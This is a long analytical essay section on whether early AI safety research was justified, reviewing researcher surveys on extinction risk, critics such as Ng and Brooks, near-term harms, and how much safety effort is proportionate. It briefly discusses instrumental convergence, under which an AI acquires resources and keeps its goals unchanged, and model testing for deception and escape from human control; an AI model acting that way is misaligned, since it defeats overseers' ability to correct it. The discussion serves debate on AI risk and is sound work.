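In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues showed respondents part of Russell's argument that a highly capable machine will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. About 70 per cent of respondents thought this was a real problem and at least moderately important, but only 5 per cent placed it among the most important in the field. Asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in AI, 63 per cent chose "less" or "much less" and about 8 per cent chose "more" or "much more".

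The blogger Scott Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, wrote on Slate Star Codex that he found this surprising. If there was a good chance that AI could be hostile to humans, he asked, shouldn't the problem be near the top of the list? By his rough estimate, 14 per cent of respondents believed that AI might arrive soon, then undergo an intelligence explosion and have goals that conflict with ours, but only about a third as many ranked the problem among the most important.

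Alexander's estimate is weak. He multiplied three percentages (50, 40 and 70) as if the beliefs were unrelated, which he acknowledged was naive. He also took the 50 per cent to be the share of respondents who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI within ten years, but Grace and colleagues had reported that the average forecast reached 10 per cent after nine years.

The published totals do not show that many people contradicted themselves. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33 per cent thought the problem was at least moderately important but less valuable to work on than others (70 + 63 − 100). Those views are consistent, since a field can have many moderately important problems. Calling the problem important or among the most important, as 39 per cent did, is harder to reconcile with rating it less valuable to work on, but as few as 2 per cent of respondents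 may have done both (39 + 63 − 100).

Alexander suggested a charitable explanation: researchers accepted the problem but saw little point in working on it yet. His less charitable explanation was that they may have accepted the arguments about AI but carried on as before because changing would be hard work and would make them look weird. Many people, for similar reasons, keep buying luxuries even though they agree the money would do more good if they gave it to the poor.

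Later results partly test whether respondents were reluctant to prioritise the problem because HLMI seemed far off. By 2023, the year by which they gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance had moved from 2061 to 2047, and the share who placed the problem in the top two categories of importance had risen from 39 to 54 per cent. Grace and colleagues found that respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems, which suggests that distance was not the only obstacle.

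The difficulty of the problem may also have held researchers back. In 2016, 33 per cent thought it was harder than other problems in the field, and by 2023, 57 per cent did. In the notation of the 2014 argument, a person can believe that *S* is very large and still expect Δ*p* to be small.

The question's wording probably affected the answers too. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to compare the problem with others in AI, but did not specify whether "valuable" meant valuable to science, to society or to the person doing the work. A computer vision researcher might think the problem vital for humanity but a poor use of their own career.

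In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) offers another explanation, that many researchers do not know the arguments well. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He contacted 1,090 people, mainly authors from one of the conferences that Grace and colleagues had used, and received 111 replies. Of these respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence, one of the two theses on which Bostrom's book rests, or knew only the name. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well.

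Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Nearly a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who would have known the vocabulary already. Field recruited most of them through a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded his study.

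Field also ran a small experiment that counts against his explanation. He gave each respondent one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Russell, and asked their opinions before and after. They became slightly more concerned on average, but not by enough to rule out chance. If respondents were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, an excerpt from one of the best-known versions should have changed their opinions more. But the sample was small, and each person read only one short text.

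Timing is the explanation with the most direct support. In Field's survey, 42 per cent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 per cent of respondents held this view and also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those opinions are hard to reconcile, unless respondents had in mind catastrophes that don't require AGI or thought the concern could wait. But the reluctance persisted in 2023, when respondents expected HLMI much sooner, so timing can't explain all of it.

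### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) thought that asking researchers for probabilities of extinction was the wrong approach. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objects that Grace and colleagues treated researchers as if they had special access to the future, and that the questions hid how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. It also notes that the organisation behind those surveys focuses on existential risk.

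A survey in the summer of 2024 was sent to 99,516 researchers who had recently published papers on AI and related subjects, and 4,260 replies were analysed. The most common answer to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent). Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. In a separate question, 87 per cent judged that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. In an earlier official survey of the British public, the corresponding figures were 57 and 28 per cent.

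The 3.4 per cent partly reflects how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They had separate categories for worries about aligning and controlling AI (4.0 per cent) and about superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 per cent). They put a respondent who wrote that AGI was approaching before we were ready for it "in terms of safety" under "safety" (1.6 per cent), and one who feared the eventual disempowerment of humans under "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent). The five categories add up to at most 12 per cent, since one answer could fall into several. Concern about advanced AI is then about as common as the most common single worry, but far from a majority view.

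These results are compatible with those of Grace and colleagues, who found that 38 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A researcher might see a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome from machines that are decades away, but be almost certain that people will use AI to spread lies at the next election. If O'Donovan asks what worries her most, she may well name the lies. She would then be in Grace's 38 per cent but not in O'Donovan's 3 per cent.

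In Grace's 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes of high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and they made up about 33 per cent of the whole sample. Since 58 per cent of all respondents gave that outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, more than half of those who did so were optimists.

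The two teams even agree about what worries researchers most. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86 per cent said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. The teams disagree mainly about which question matters. O'Donovan's open question is better for finding out which problems researchers would like governments to deal with now. But stakes depend on both the size of a harm and its probability, and asking people for their greatest worry measures neither, so the probabilities are more useful for testing the first premise, despite their faults.

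More recent estimates are much more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts anonymously rated 24 kinds of risk, read one another's reasons and then revised their ratings. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Even with practical precautions, the experts put all 24 above 5 per cent.

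The threshold for "catastrophic" was much lower here than in the other surveys. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would more than $100 billion in financial losses or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. The 18 risk categories also overlap. If they were independent, a 10 per cent chance of each would imply at least an 85 per cent chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030 (1 − 0.9^18). If they overlapped completely, the chance could be as low as 21.5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall figure, and they warn that their numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

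It is also unclear how much of this danger the experts thought AI would add. After Slattery (2026) announced the results in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of risk. If not, he suggested, people might be associating AI with existing dangers. The objection is strongest for misinformation, inequality and environmental harm, which have many other causes. The study therefore adds little to the evidence about extinction, although it does suggest that experts no longer expect large harms from AI to come only in later decades.

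### How far to trust the answers

Small changes of wording can move researchers' forecasts by decades. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked others nearly the same question about every occupation, and the forecast didn't reach 50 per cent until 2116. Even for the question about tasks, the forecast wait for a 50 per cent chance was 17 years when respondents named a year for each given probability, and 34 years when they named a probability for each given year.

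Estimates of risk may be just as fragile. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of other rare events. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but nobody has run the same test on them. Participants in a forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues mention put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent, not far below the 5 per cent median among AI researchers.

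Low response rates are a more familiar problem. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed replies from only 4.3 per cent of the people they invited. In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were about 69 per cent as likely as the average invitee to answer Grace and colleagues' survey, and people in industry were 61 per cent as likely. The results therefore under-represent senior researchers and the companies that build the largest systems.

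There is less evidence that worried people were more likely to take part. Grace and colleagues' invitations described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and just 10 per cent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Even if everyone who didn't respond to the 2023 survey thought the danger negligible, about a thousand published AI researchers would still have given at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. That would be only about 6 per cent of the people contacted, but too many to dismiss as a fringe.

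One of the forecasts has already missed by a wide margin. In 2023 respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A proof found with AI settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, only three years later. The comparison is not exact, because Grace and colleagues specified that the machine should work without human help, and a 50 per cent date allows for earlier success.

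Researchers have sometimes expected AI to progress faster than it did. In 2016 they expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within about six years, but in 2023 a new set of respondents still placed this in the future. On the largest question, when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, their forecasts have only moved earlier. The date by which they gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance moved up by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months before the next survey.

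Researchers who underestimated the speed of AI progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger, because Grace and colleagues asked them what would happen once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existed, whenever that might be. But the error does undermine the best reason respondents in 2016 had for thinking that work on Russell's problem could wait.

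## Whether early research would help and what it would displace

Research begun decades before anyone builds a dangerous machine may achieve nothing, or too little to justify the money and effort. If so, premises 3 and 4 of the 2014 argument fail, even if the stakes are large and few people are working on the problem. Critics said that it was too early to start, that later researchers would do the useful work better, and that more immediate harms deserved the effort more. The first objection looks weak now. The other two are stronger, but neither was a good reason to do nothing in 2014.

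### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu and previously an AI researcher at Stanford and Google, made the best-known version of the argument that it is too early for this work. In an interview from early 2015, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be overcrowded in hundreds of years, once people had colonised it, but he saw nothing productive to do about that yet. Evil machines might also be hundreds or thousands of years off, and he did not know "how to productively work on that".

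Ng's judgement about tractability does not follow from his forecast. Astronomers can usefully track an asteroid that could not hit the Earth for a century. But he did have a technical reason for thinking the danger remote, which he explained to Fortune (2015) that September. Deep learning's successes had come from supervised learning, in which a system learns from many labelled examples to produce an output from an input, such as a caption from a picture. People also learn by just looking at the world and working things out, and for that kind of learning, he said, computers had only "incredibly rudimentary algorithms".

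Because Ng named the obstacle, we can check when researchers overcame it. Large language models gain most of their abilities by predicting the next word in huge amounts of unlabelled text. OpenAI's GPT-3, which could write passable essays and simple programs, came out in 2020, less than five years after the interview. Better forecasts were available at the time. Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) quotes an interview in which Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted an AI boom around 2020 and then a decade of rapid progress.

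The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the factory robot Baxter, was blunter than Ng. In his essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he told everyone to relax and called worrying about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years a mistake and an "immense waste of time".

Brooks based this on how little machines understood. A deep learning system could pick out videos of cats without knowing that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. The Roomba, perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world, treated a person as one more obstacle and did not know that houses existed. Faster computers alone would not fix this. Engineers had been building aircraft for over a century before they could land one on a branch as birds do, and they needed new mathematics. Brooks wrote that, with spectacular luck, researchers might build AI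 with the intentionality of a lizard in thirty years.

Brooks also cited a review of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than anyone else and that people tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead. He concluded that no one knows and everyone is guessing. But that applies to his own estimate of a "few hundred years" as much as to anyone else's estimate of twenty. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave an estimate more consistent with this uncertainty when he told the researcher David McAllester that human-level AI was between five and five hundred years away.

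Twelve years later, language models built with deep learning can explain how a cat differs from a salamander and what would follow if it didn't. Brooks thought deep learning did not help with either ability. Progress has been slower on robots with human dexterity, which he also thought a malevolent AI would need to succeed.

That November, Brooks contributed to an Edge.org discussion of *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. The physicist Lee Smolin complained there that worried people offered only a prediction from Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why a clever robot would want to depose its masters, and accused the worriers of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. The writer Kevin Kelly could not see what a program would gain by making itself unalterable.

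Muehlhauser, who was still running MIRI, answered them in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). He did not rely on Moore's law, and he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most leading AI scientists did. He replied to Pinker and Kelly with the instrumental convergence thesis, under which even a machine that only calculates digits of pi has reason to acquire more computers and keep its goals unchanged. This adequately answers their doubts about whether the danger exists, but someone who accepts that it does may still think it too early to start research on it.

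### Why a distant danger might need early work

Russell's contribution to the Edge discussion began with Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", and Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. If an eminent physicist can be wrong that quickly, nobody should put much weight on an eminent roboticist's prediction of "centuries". The story is a good reason to doubt Ng and Brooks as forecasters, but a much weaker argument for early research. Szilard had the idea in September 1933 but did not see it begin to work in uranium until March 1939, after other scientists had discovered fission. Before then, nobody could have designed a safe reactor, however worried they were, because nobody knew what it would run on.

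Russell also gave the more practical answer that even fairly unintelligent machines would need to be aligned with human values if they were to work around people, so researchers could study the problem on systems that already existed or soon would. GiveWell quotes his explanation of why the problem arises. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* < *n*, it will often push the other variables to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those.

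If a self-driving car's objective includes only its arrival time, it will set its speed, its passengers' comfort and its distance from the nearest cyclist to whatever values get it there soonest. This can happen without the car being conscious, malicious or more intelligent than a person, so Ng's remark that he saw no path for today's software to "turn evil" does not address this risk.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell revised Ng's Mars comparison. He thought AI was more like a project to move the human race to Mars with no plan for what people would breathe when they arrived. The two comparisons differ over when the trouble starts. A colony would become overcrowded slowly, generations after it succeeded, and its residents could see it happening, but they would need air on the first day. Ng's comparison therefore fits only if people will have plenty of time to notice and correct a problem with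 advanced AI.

In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Muehlhauser also argued that research should start at once because he thought it would take several decades, not because he thought human-level AI would come soon. The email from the aliens in Russell's slides, which gives 30 to 50 years' notice, relies on the same idea. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI who sided with Bostrom in the Edge discussion, also expected the inquiry to be slow, because it would need lawyers, philosophers and many others as well as computer scientists.

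A little arithmetic shows when lead time matters. Suppose that the research takes *L* years and that human-level AI arrives in *T* years. Putting off the start by *d* years makes the difference between finishing in time and not finishing if

*L* ≤ *T* < *L* + *d*

Muehlhauser cited the median forecasts of the most-cited AI scientists, who gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. If the research took thirty years, it would finish in 2044 if it began in 2014 and in 2054 if it began ten years later, so the delay would be decisive if human-level AI arrived between those dates. Drawing straight lines between the forecasts puts the probability of that at about 17 per cent. If Ng was right that human-level AI was hundreds of years away, the probability is zero.

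The thirty years are an assumption, and Muehlhauser's "several decades" is little more than one. He said that making advanced AI safe looked harder than managing climate change, but didn't say which steps would take so long. If he was right about the time needed, the speed of progress since 2014 is bad news, because that much time may not be left.

### Leaving the work to people who understand the systems

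In 2015, GiveWell raised a harder objection to its own case for funding the area. It thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so other people might do the most important work later, when the risks were "more imminent and comprehensible", and make the early efforts redundant or inefficient.

There were good reasons to take this seriously. GiveWell thought that narrower systems might change the world and the nature of the risks before anyone built a fully general AI. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had argued that people might well build tools that answer questions before they built agents that act, which would change the situation for anyone preparing. McAllester, who took the long-term danger seriously, expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to provide an "excellent test bed" for ways of keeping later machines friendly. Muehlhauser himself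 conceded that the technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of AI research.

Muehlhauser added that the world might cooperate once the danger was close, as it did in 1987, when governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But that example supports starting research early. In 1974, two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out how the chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and without that research governments would have had no basis for an agreement.

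GiveWell replied to its own objection partly by questioning the timetable, since many researchers saw a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI within ten years. It also thought that a mature research field might need to exist years before advanced AI did, and that building one could take a long time. Steinhardt worried that a machine that learns from experience and thinks much faster than a person might change too quickly for engineers to work by trial and error. If so, later researchers would understand the systems no better than earlier researchers did. But GiveWell also noted that chess programs took decades to go from the level of a strong human player to beating everyone.

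In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) examined when an hour of such work does the most good. As a philosopher at FHI he had an interest in the answer, but he found reasons both to wait and to start early. One strong reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness, is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Other reasons favour starting particular kinds of work early. It is easier to set a field's course before its habits are settled. People who improve their skills early can use them for longer, and a field that grows early has more people to do the work later. Some research also has serial depth, where each step depends on the one before, so a thousand people in the final year can't replace ten who began a decade earlier.

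Ord concluded that people should spend more of the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose a researcher spent 2014 on a technical problem that had a one-in-five chance of still mattering later. That would produce an expected 0.2 years of useful work. If the researcher had instead spent the year recruiting one person who then worked for ten years, with an even chance that the work mattered, the expected result would be five useful years.

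Ord thus concedes much of GiveWell's objection on technical results, but rejects it for the field as a whole. If he was right, the shortage of people preparing to do serious research was worse than the shortage of research itself, and the 2014 article asked for slightly the wrong thing. The two are hard to separate in practice, though. Doctoral students join a field because it has open problems, papers to build on and supervisors who understand them, so somebody has to do some of the research early even if most of it goes out of date.

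### What language models did to the earlier work

Both sides can cite large language models in support of their view. People who favoured waiting can say that the models look very different from the machines early safety researchers had in mind. Steinhardt had expected AI to acquire knowledge much more easily than values, but language models learned a good deal about what people want and approve of from the same text they learned facts from. MIRI's work in mathematical logic has had little influence on how companies train the models. Karnofsky was also roughly right about the order of development, since chatbots that answered questions came before capable agents.

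Bostrom's illustrations were of little practical help. In *Superintelligence*, he imagined an AI whose only goal was to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, and which turned the Solar System into computing hardware to do it. He wanted to show how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster, but the scenario would not have helped an engineer in 2014 guess what the systems of 2026 would be like or how they would go wrong.

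People who favoured starting early can point to research topics that have remained relevant. In 2015 Steinhardt and GiveWell's other scientific adviser, Dario Amodei, recommended research on algorithms that learn values from people, systems that detect when they are likely to be wrong, decisions that people can understand, and performance that holds up when the context changes. All four are still problems for language models. In 2017 Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for learning values in which people compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot, and a neural network learned from their choices what to reward. OpenAI later adapted this method to train ChatGPT.

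This method is the clearest case of early safety research reaching today's systems, but it also advanced capabilities by making chatbots helpful enough to sell. Companies that wanted to sell chatbots might also have found it without help from people worried about superintelligence. In that case, the early work brought the method forward by a few years, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than it seems.

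Early theory was useful because it gave people an idea of what to look for. Companies now test their models for deception and for attempts to escape human control. The instrumental convergence thesis predicted such behaviour years before there were machines to test it on.

On the whole, the technical work that lasted was on learning systems that already existed in some simple form. Work that started from an imagined finished machine has been less useful to engineers. This supports Russell's practical argument and much of GiveWell's objection. But GiveWell also assumed that the risks would become understandable as they became imminent. Language models went from writing passable paragraphs to doing professional work in a few years. Researchers still cannot explain most of what happens inside them, so waiting to understand the systems would have delayed the research past the point where they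 were in professional use.

### Nearer harms first

A researcher might agree with all of this and still think that present problems matter more. *Rise of Concerns About AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), a viewpoint in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, is the fullest statement of that view from inside the field. Thomas Dietterich was then president of the AAAI, and Horvitz was a former president.

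In their 2015 article "Rise of Concerns about AI", Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz doubted that an intelligence explosion was possible, because it conflicted with what computer scientists knew about how computational complexity limits learning and reasoning. They acknowledged that nobody had explored the question formally, and that machines that redesign themselves might still make significant jumps in ability. They also pointed out that a system given control of weapons, financial markets or equipment for making biologically active molecules, without careful oversight, could be dangerous even if it wasn't especially intelligent.

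Dietterich and Horvitz were more concerned about five nearer kinds of risk.

| Risk | What goes wrong | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | The software contains errors, or a system that learned from data meets something unforeseen | Testing as strict as for autopilots and spacecraft, and a monitoring layer that checks behaviour against the designers' intentions |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers tamper with a system's training data or with the preferences written into it | Confidence that a system can survive large attacks before it makes high-stakes decisions |
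| The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" | A system carries out an instruction literally | Systems that reason about what people intend, and stop to ask for directions |
| Shared autonomy | Control passes suddenly to a person who has not been paying attention, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot | Systems that foresee the handover and tell the person what they need to know |
| Socioeconomic effects | Automation changes who has work and widens the gap between rich and poor | Research with economists and political scientists, and policies that share the gains |

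They wanted computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control even if the danger seemed tiny and remote, but they thought it was more important for the field to concentrate on the near-term list. For superintelligence, they proposed that researchers first study whether it, or anything else, could lead to even a temporary loss of control, then develop safety practices if they found a significant risk.

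But the near-term list already contains the long-term problem. Dietterich and Horvitz illustrate the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem with a self-driving car that is told to get to the airport as quickly as possible and drives at 125 miles an hour. This is Russell's system with too few variables in its objective, and Dietterich and Horvitz say that many stories of out-of-control superintelligence are variations on the same problem. Someone who taught cars to work out what their passengers meant would be working on both lists. GiveWell noticed a similar overlap in surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment. Where the lists overlap, putting near-term work first displaces little or no long-term work.

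Where the two kinds of research do not overlap, the ranking of problems does not settle which one the next researcher should have worked on. Bugs and cyberattacks may well have been bigger problems than superintelligence in 2015, but the year before, American agencies had spent about 400 times as much on cybersecurity as the narrow safety field had spent altogether. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted more of both, but did not ask where one more person would make the most difference.

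By a rough estimate, early safety research would have displaced little other work. Doubling the narrow field in 2014 would have cost another $1.75 million. If all of that had come from the federal budget for high-confidence software, that budget would have shrunk by 0.8 per cent. Talented people are harder to replace than money, but the share of them needed was also small. The narrow field had room for perhaps seven to fourteen full-time researchers, while two machine learning conferences alone had more than 1,600 authors in 2015. In the notation of the 2014 argument, *C* was therefore small. It would have been larger if the extra researchers had been among the few people driving the whole field forward, and it rises as the safety field grows.

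### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics have also argued that the long-term worry takes attention away from other problems, even if few researchers work on it. In his Edge talk, Lanier imagined cheap killer drones that anyone could make with a 3-D printer, and asked if it mattered whether terrorists or an AI sent them out. He argued that the danger lay in the drones, so worrying about the algorithm was "a massive misdirection" from the political problem of controlling such devices. He made a similar point about jobs, saying that people who marvel at automatic translation forget the millions of human translators whose work trains it and who get nothing for it.

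MIRI replied that Lanier's argument is like saying that humans rule the planet because of their bodies and not their intelligence. That reply is fair up to a point, since a clever enough opponent finds or makes the tools it needs. Lanier was still right that societies need rules about killer drones whoever is guiding them, but he did not show that worrying about AI kept anyone from writing them.

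According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), Ng said that hype about evil AI was helping to "whitewash" the much more serious problem of lost jobs. Similar complaints became common in 2023, when fear of extinction from AI became front-page news. Critics said this fear distracted people from algorithmic bias, poor working conditions and AI's harm to the environment.

O'Donovan and colleagues repeated the argument in 2026, based on their survey of AI researchers. They wrote that AI safety science had prioritized speculative, long-term risks over immediate ones that fall unequally. They want policymakers and researchers to work on harms that already worry the public, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Researchers and the British public agreed on which three harms were most likely: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

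That agreement is a good reason to take those harms seriously, and it may make laws against them easier to pass. But it is a poor guide to where extra research would do the most good, because a problem that already worries everybody is less likely to be neglected. In the survey, 51 per cent of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, so as a group they did not treat advanced AI as mere speculation. O'Donovan and colleagues also offer no evidence that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other.

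In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants remained more concerned about these present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

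The two researchers were probably not hoping for this result. Hoes called the long-term scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* expresses annoyance at the phrase but welcomes the finding. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

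The experiments are good evidence of what members of the public say they worry about shortly after reading headlines, but not of what happens to funding or policy. A survey respondent can worry about many problems at once, but a research council cannot spend the same money twice, and a parliament has limited time for debate. Years of news coverage might also have effects that a few headlines do not. To find out, someone would have to compare the grants, hearings and jobs devoted to present harms before and after 2023, and even then the general boom in AI would make the figures hard to interpret.

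If worries about extinction and about present harms compete for the public's attention, extinction seems to be the weaker of the two. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern about AI more than messages about extinction did. They want the public to press for better governance of AI, and they advise campaigners to talk about harms to people's everyday lives. People who care most about extinction may therefore have a practical reason to draw attention to present harms as well.

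### A few capable people

In May 2015 Scott Alexander argued that sceptics and believers in AI risk were much closer than they sounded. Tired of articles saying that real AI researchers did not worry about superintelligence, he listed ten living ones who took it seriously, including Russell, Legg, McAllester and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In his account, both sides thought that "a couple of bright people" should start on preliminary aspects of the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. They differed mainly in which of these points they stressed.

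Alexander had some good evidence. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and whom he called probably the most vocal sceptic, said that people should think about an AI uprising and design precautions even if it was very unlikely and very far off. Horvitz told an interviewer that the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance was small. Many sceptics had also signed an open letter that January supporting more research on making AI safe and beneficial.

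Not everyone agreed, however, and Brooks, who thought the whole subject a waste of time, does not fit Alexander's description of a sceptic. Some of the support was also fairly weak. LeCun had in mind something like the bioethics panels of the 1970s, and added that there was "quite a bit of time". Ng told Fortune (2016) that he did not mind other people starting committees on the subject but did not want to join one. If every capable researcher leaves the work to others, it may not get done.

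Alexander's formula also leaves open how many people would be enough. FHI and MIRI already employed more than a couple of bright people in 2014, so anyone who took the sceptics' half literally would have to conclude that the world was already doing what it should and that the complaint by Hawking and his co-authors was unfounded.

The believers wanted much more than Alexander's half-joking summary suggested. Muehlhauser had pointed out the previous November that thousands of researchers and policymakers were working on climate change and only a handful on the safety of advanced AI. He wanted much less of the best talent to go into climate change and much more into AI safety. One of Alexander's readers commented that he supposed he was a fanatic, because he wanted more than a few people working on the problem.

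Alexander acknowledged serious differences over how quickly people needed to act. He thought these depended mostly on whether AI might improve so suddenly that there would be no time to deal with problems as they arose, a possibility he suspected most AI researchers had not understood. But people who agree about how suddenly AI might improve can still disagree about how many researchers should work on the problem, because they may differ over how likely a disaster is, how much an extra researcher would help, and what else that researcher might be doing. A sceptic who wanted two people on the problem and a believer who wanted two thousand could both have accepted Alexander's summary.

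## What effort would be proportionate to the stakes

Participants in a conference at Asilomar agreed in 2017 on the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles*, two of which call for effort in proportion to what AI might do. Under Principle 20, people should plan for and manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", because it could profoundly change the history of life on Earth. Principle 21 requires planning and mitigation efforts for AI's risks that are "commensurate with their expected impact". The California Legislature's 2023 resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles*, repeats both principles word for word.

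Neither principle specifies how much effort is enough, so someone who thinks four small institutes are plenty and someone who wants thousands of researchers can both claim to follow them. Under Principle 2, research on the beneficial use of AI should accompany investments in it, but the principle doesn't specify what share should go to that research.

The philosopher Patrick Lin raised this problem within months. Interviewed by Conn (2017) for *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, he asked whether "commensurate" refers to the probability of a harm, the damage it would do, or the two multiplied together. He thought each reading could lead to a different conclusion.

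### Three ways to measure proportion

Read most literally, principle 21 calls for effort in proportion to expected loss, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Lin worried that huge harms "break the formula", and he gave 0.000001 per cent as an example of a tiny probability. American agencies will typically spend about $10 million to prevent one expected death, a sum known as the value of a statistical life. At that price, the lives of the 320 million Americans of 2014 were worth $3.2 quadrillion. Even Lin's one chance in 100 million of losing them all is an expected loss of $32 million, 18 times what the narrow safety field spent that year.

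Nate Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, had a different objection. He told Conn that attention should be proportional to "the expected usefulness of the attention", since people may be able to do little about the largest risk. His view leads to an economist's rule that spending should continue until the next dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit.

The two measures can lead to very different spending. Suppose one risk has an expected loss of $1 trillion, and spending another $1 billion on it would reduce that loss by 0.01 per cent, or $100 million. A smaller risk has an expected loss of $10 billion, and $1 billion would halve it. If spending were proportional to expected loss, the larger risk would get 100 times as much money as the smaller one. By the economist's measure, the next billion would go to the smaller risk, where it would save $5 billion, and nothing would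 go to the larger.

Effort can also be set relative to spending on capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites two well-known proposals of this kind. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. The following year Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For comparison, Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its research computing to safety in one week of 2026.

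A ratio is simple to state, and it makes some sense for the people who create a danger to pay for reducing it. But the ratio has no direct connection to the stakes. A company would owe the same third whether it had found a cheap way to make its systems safe or was building something exceptionally dangerous. The ratio also depends on what counts as safety research, and for 2014 the choice of definition could change it by a factor of several hundred.

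Only the economist's measure follows from the 2014 argument, because it applies the inequality Δ*p* × *S* > *C* to one dollar at a time. It is also the hardest to use, since it requires an estimate of Δ*p*.

### Why a neglected problem may not be underfunded

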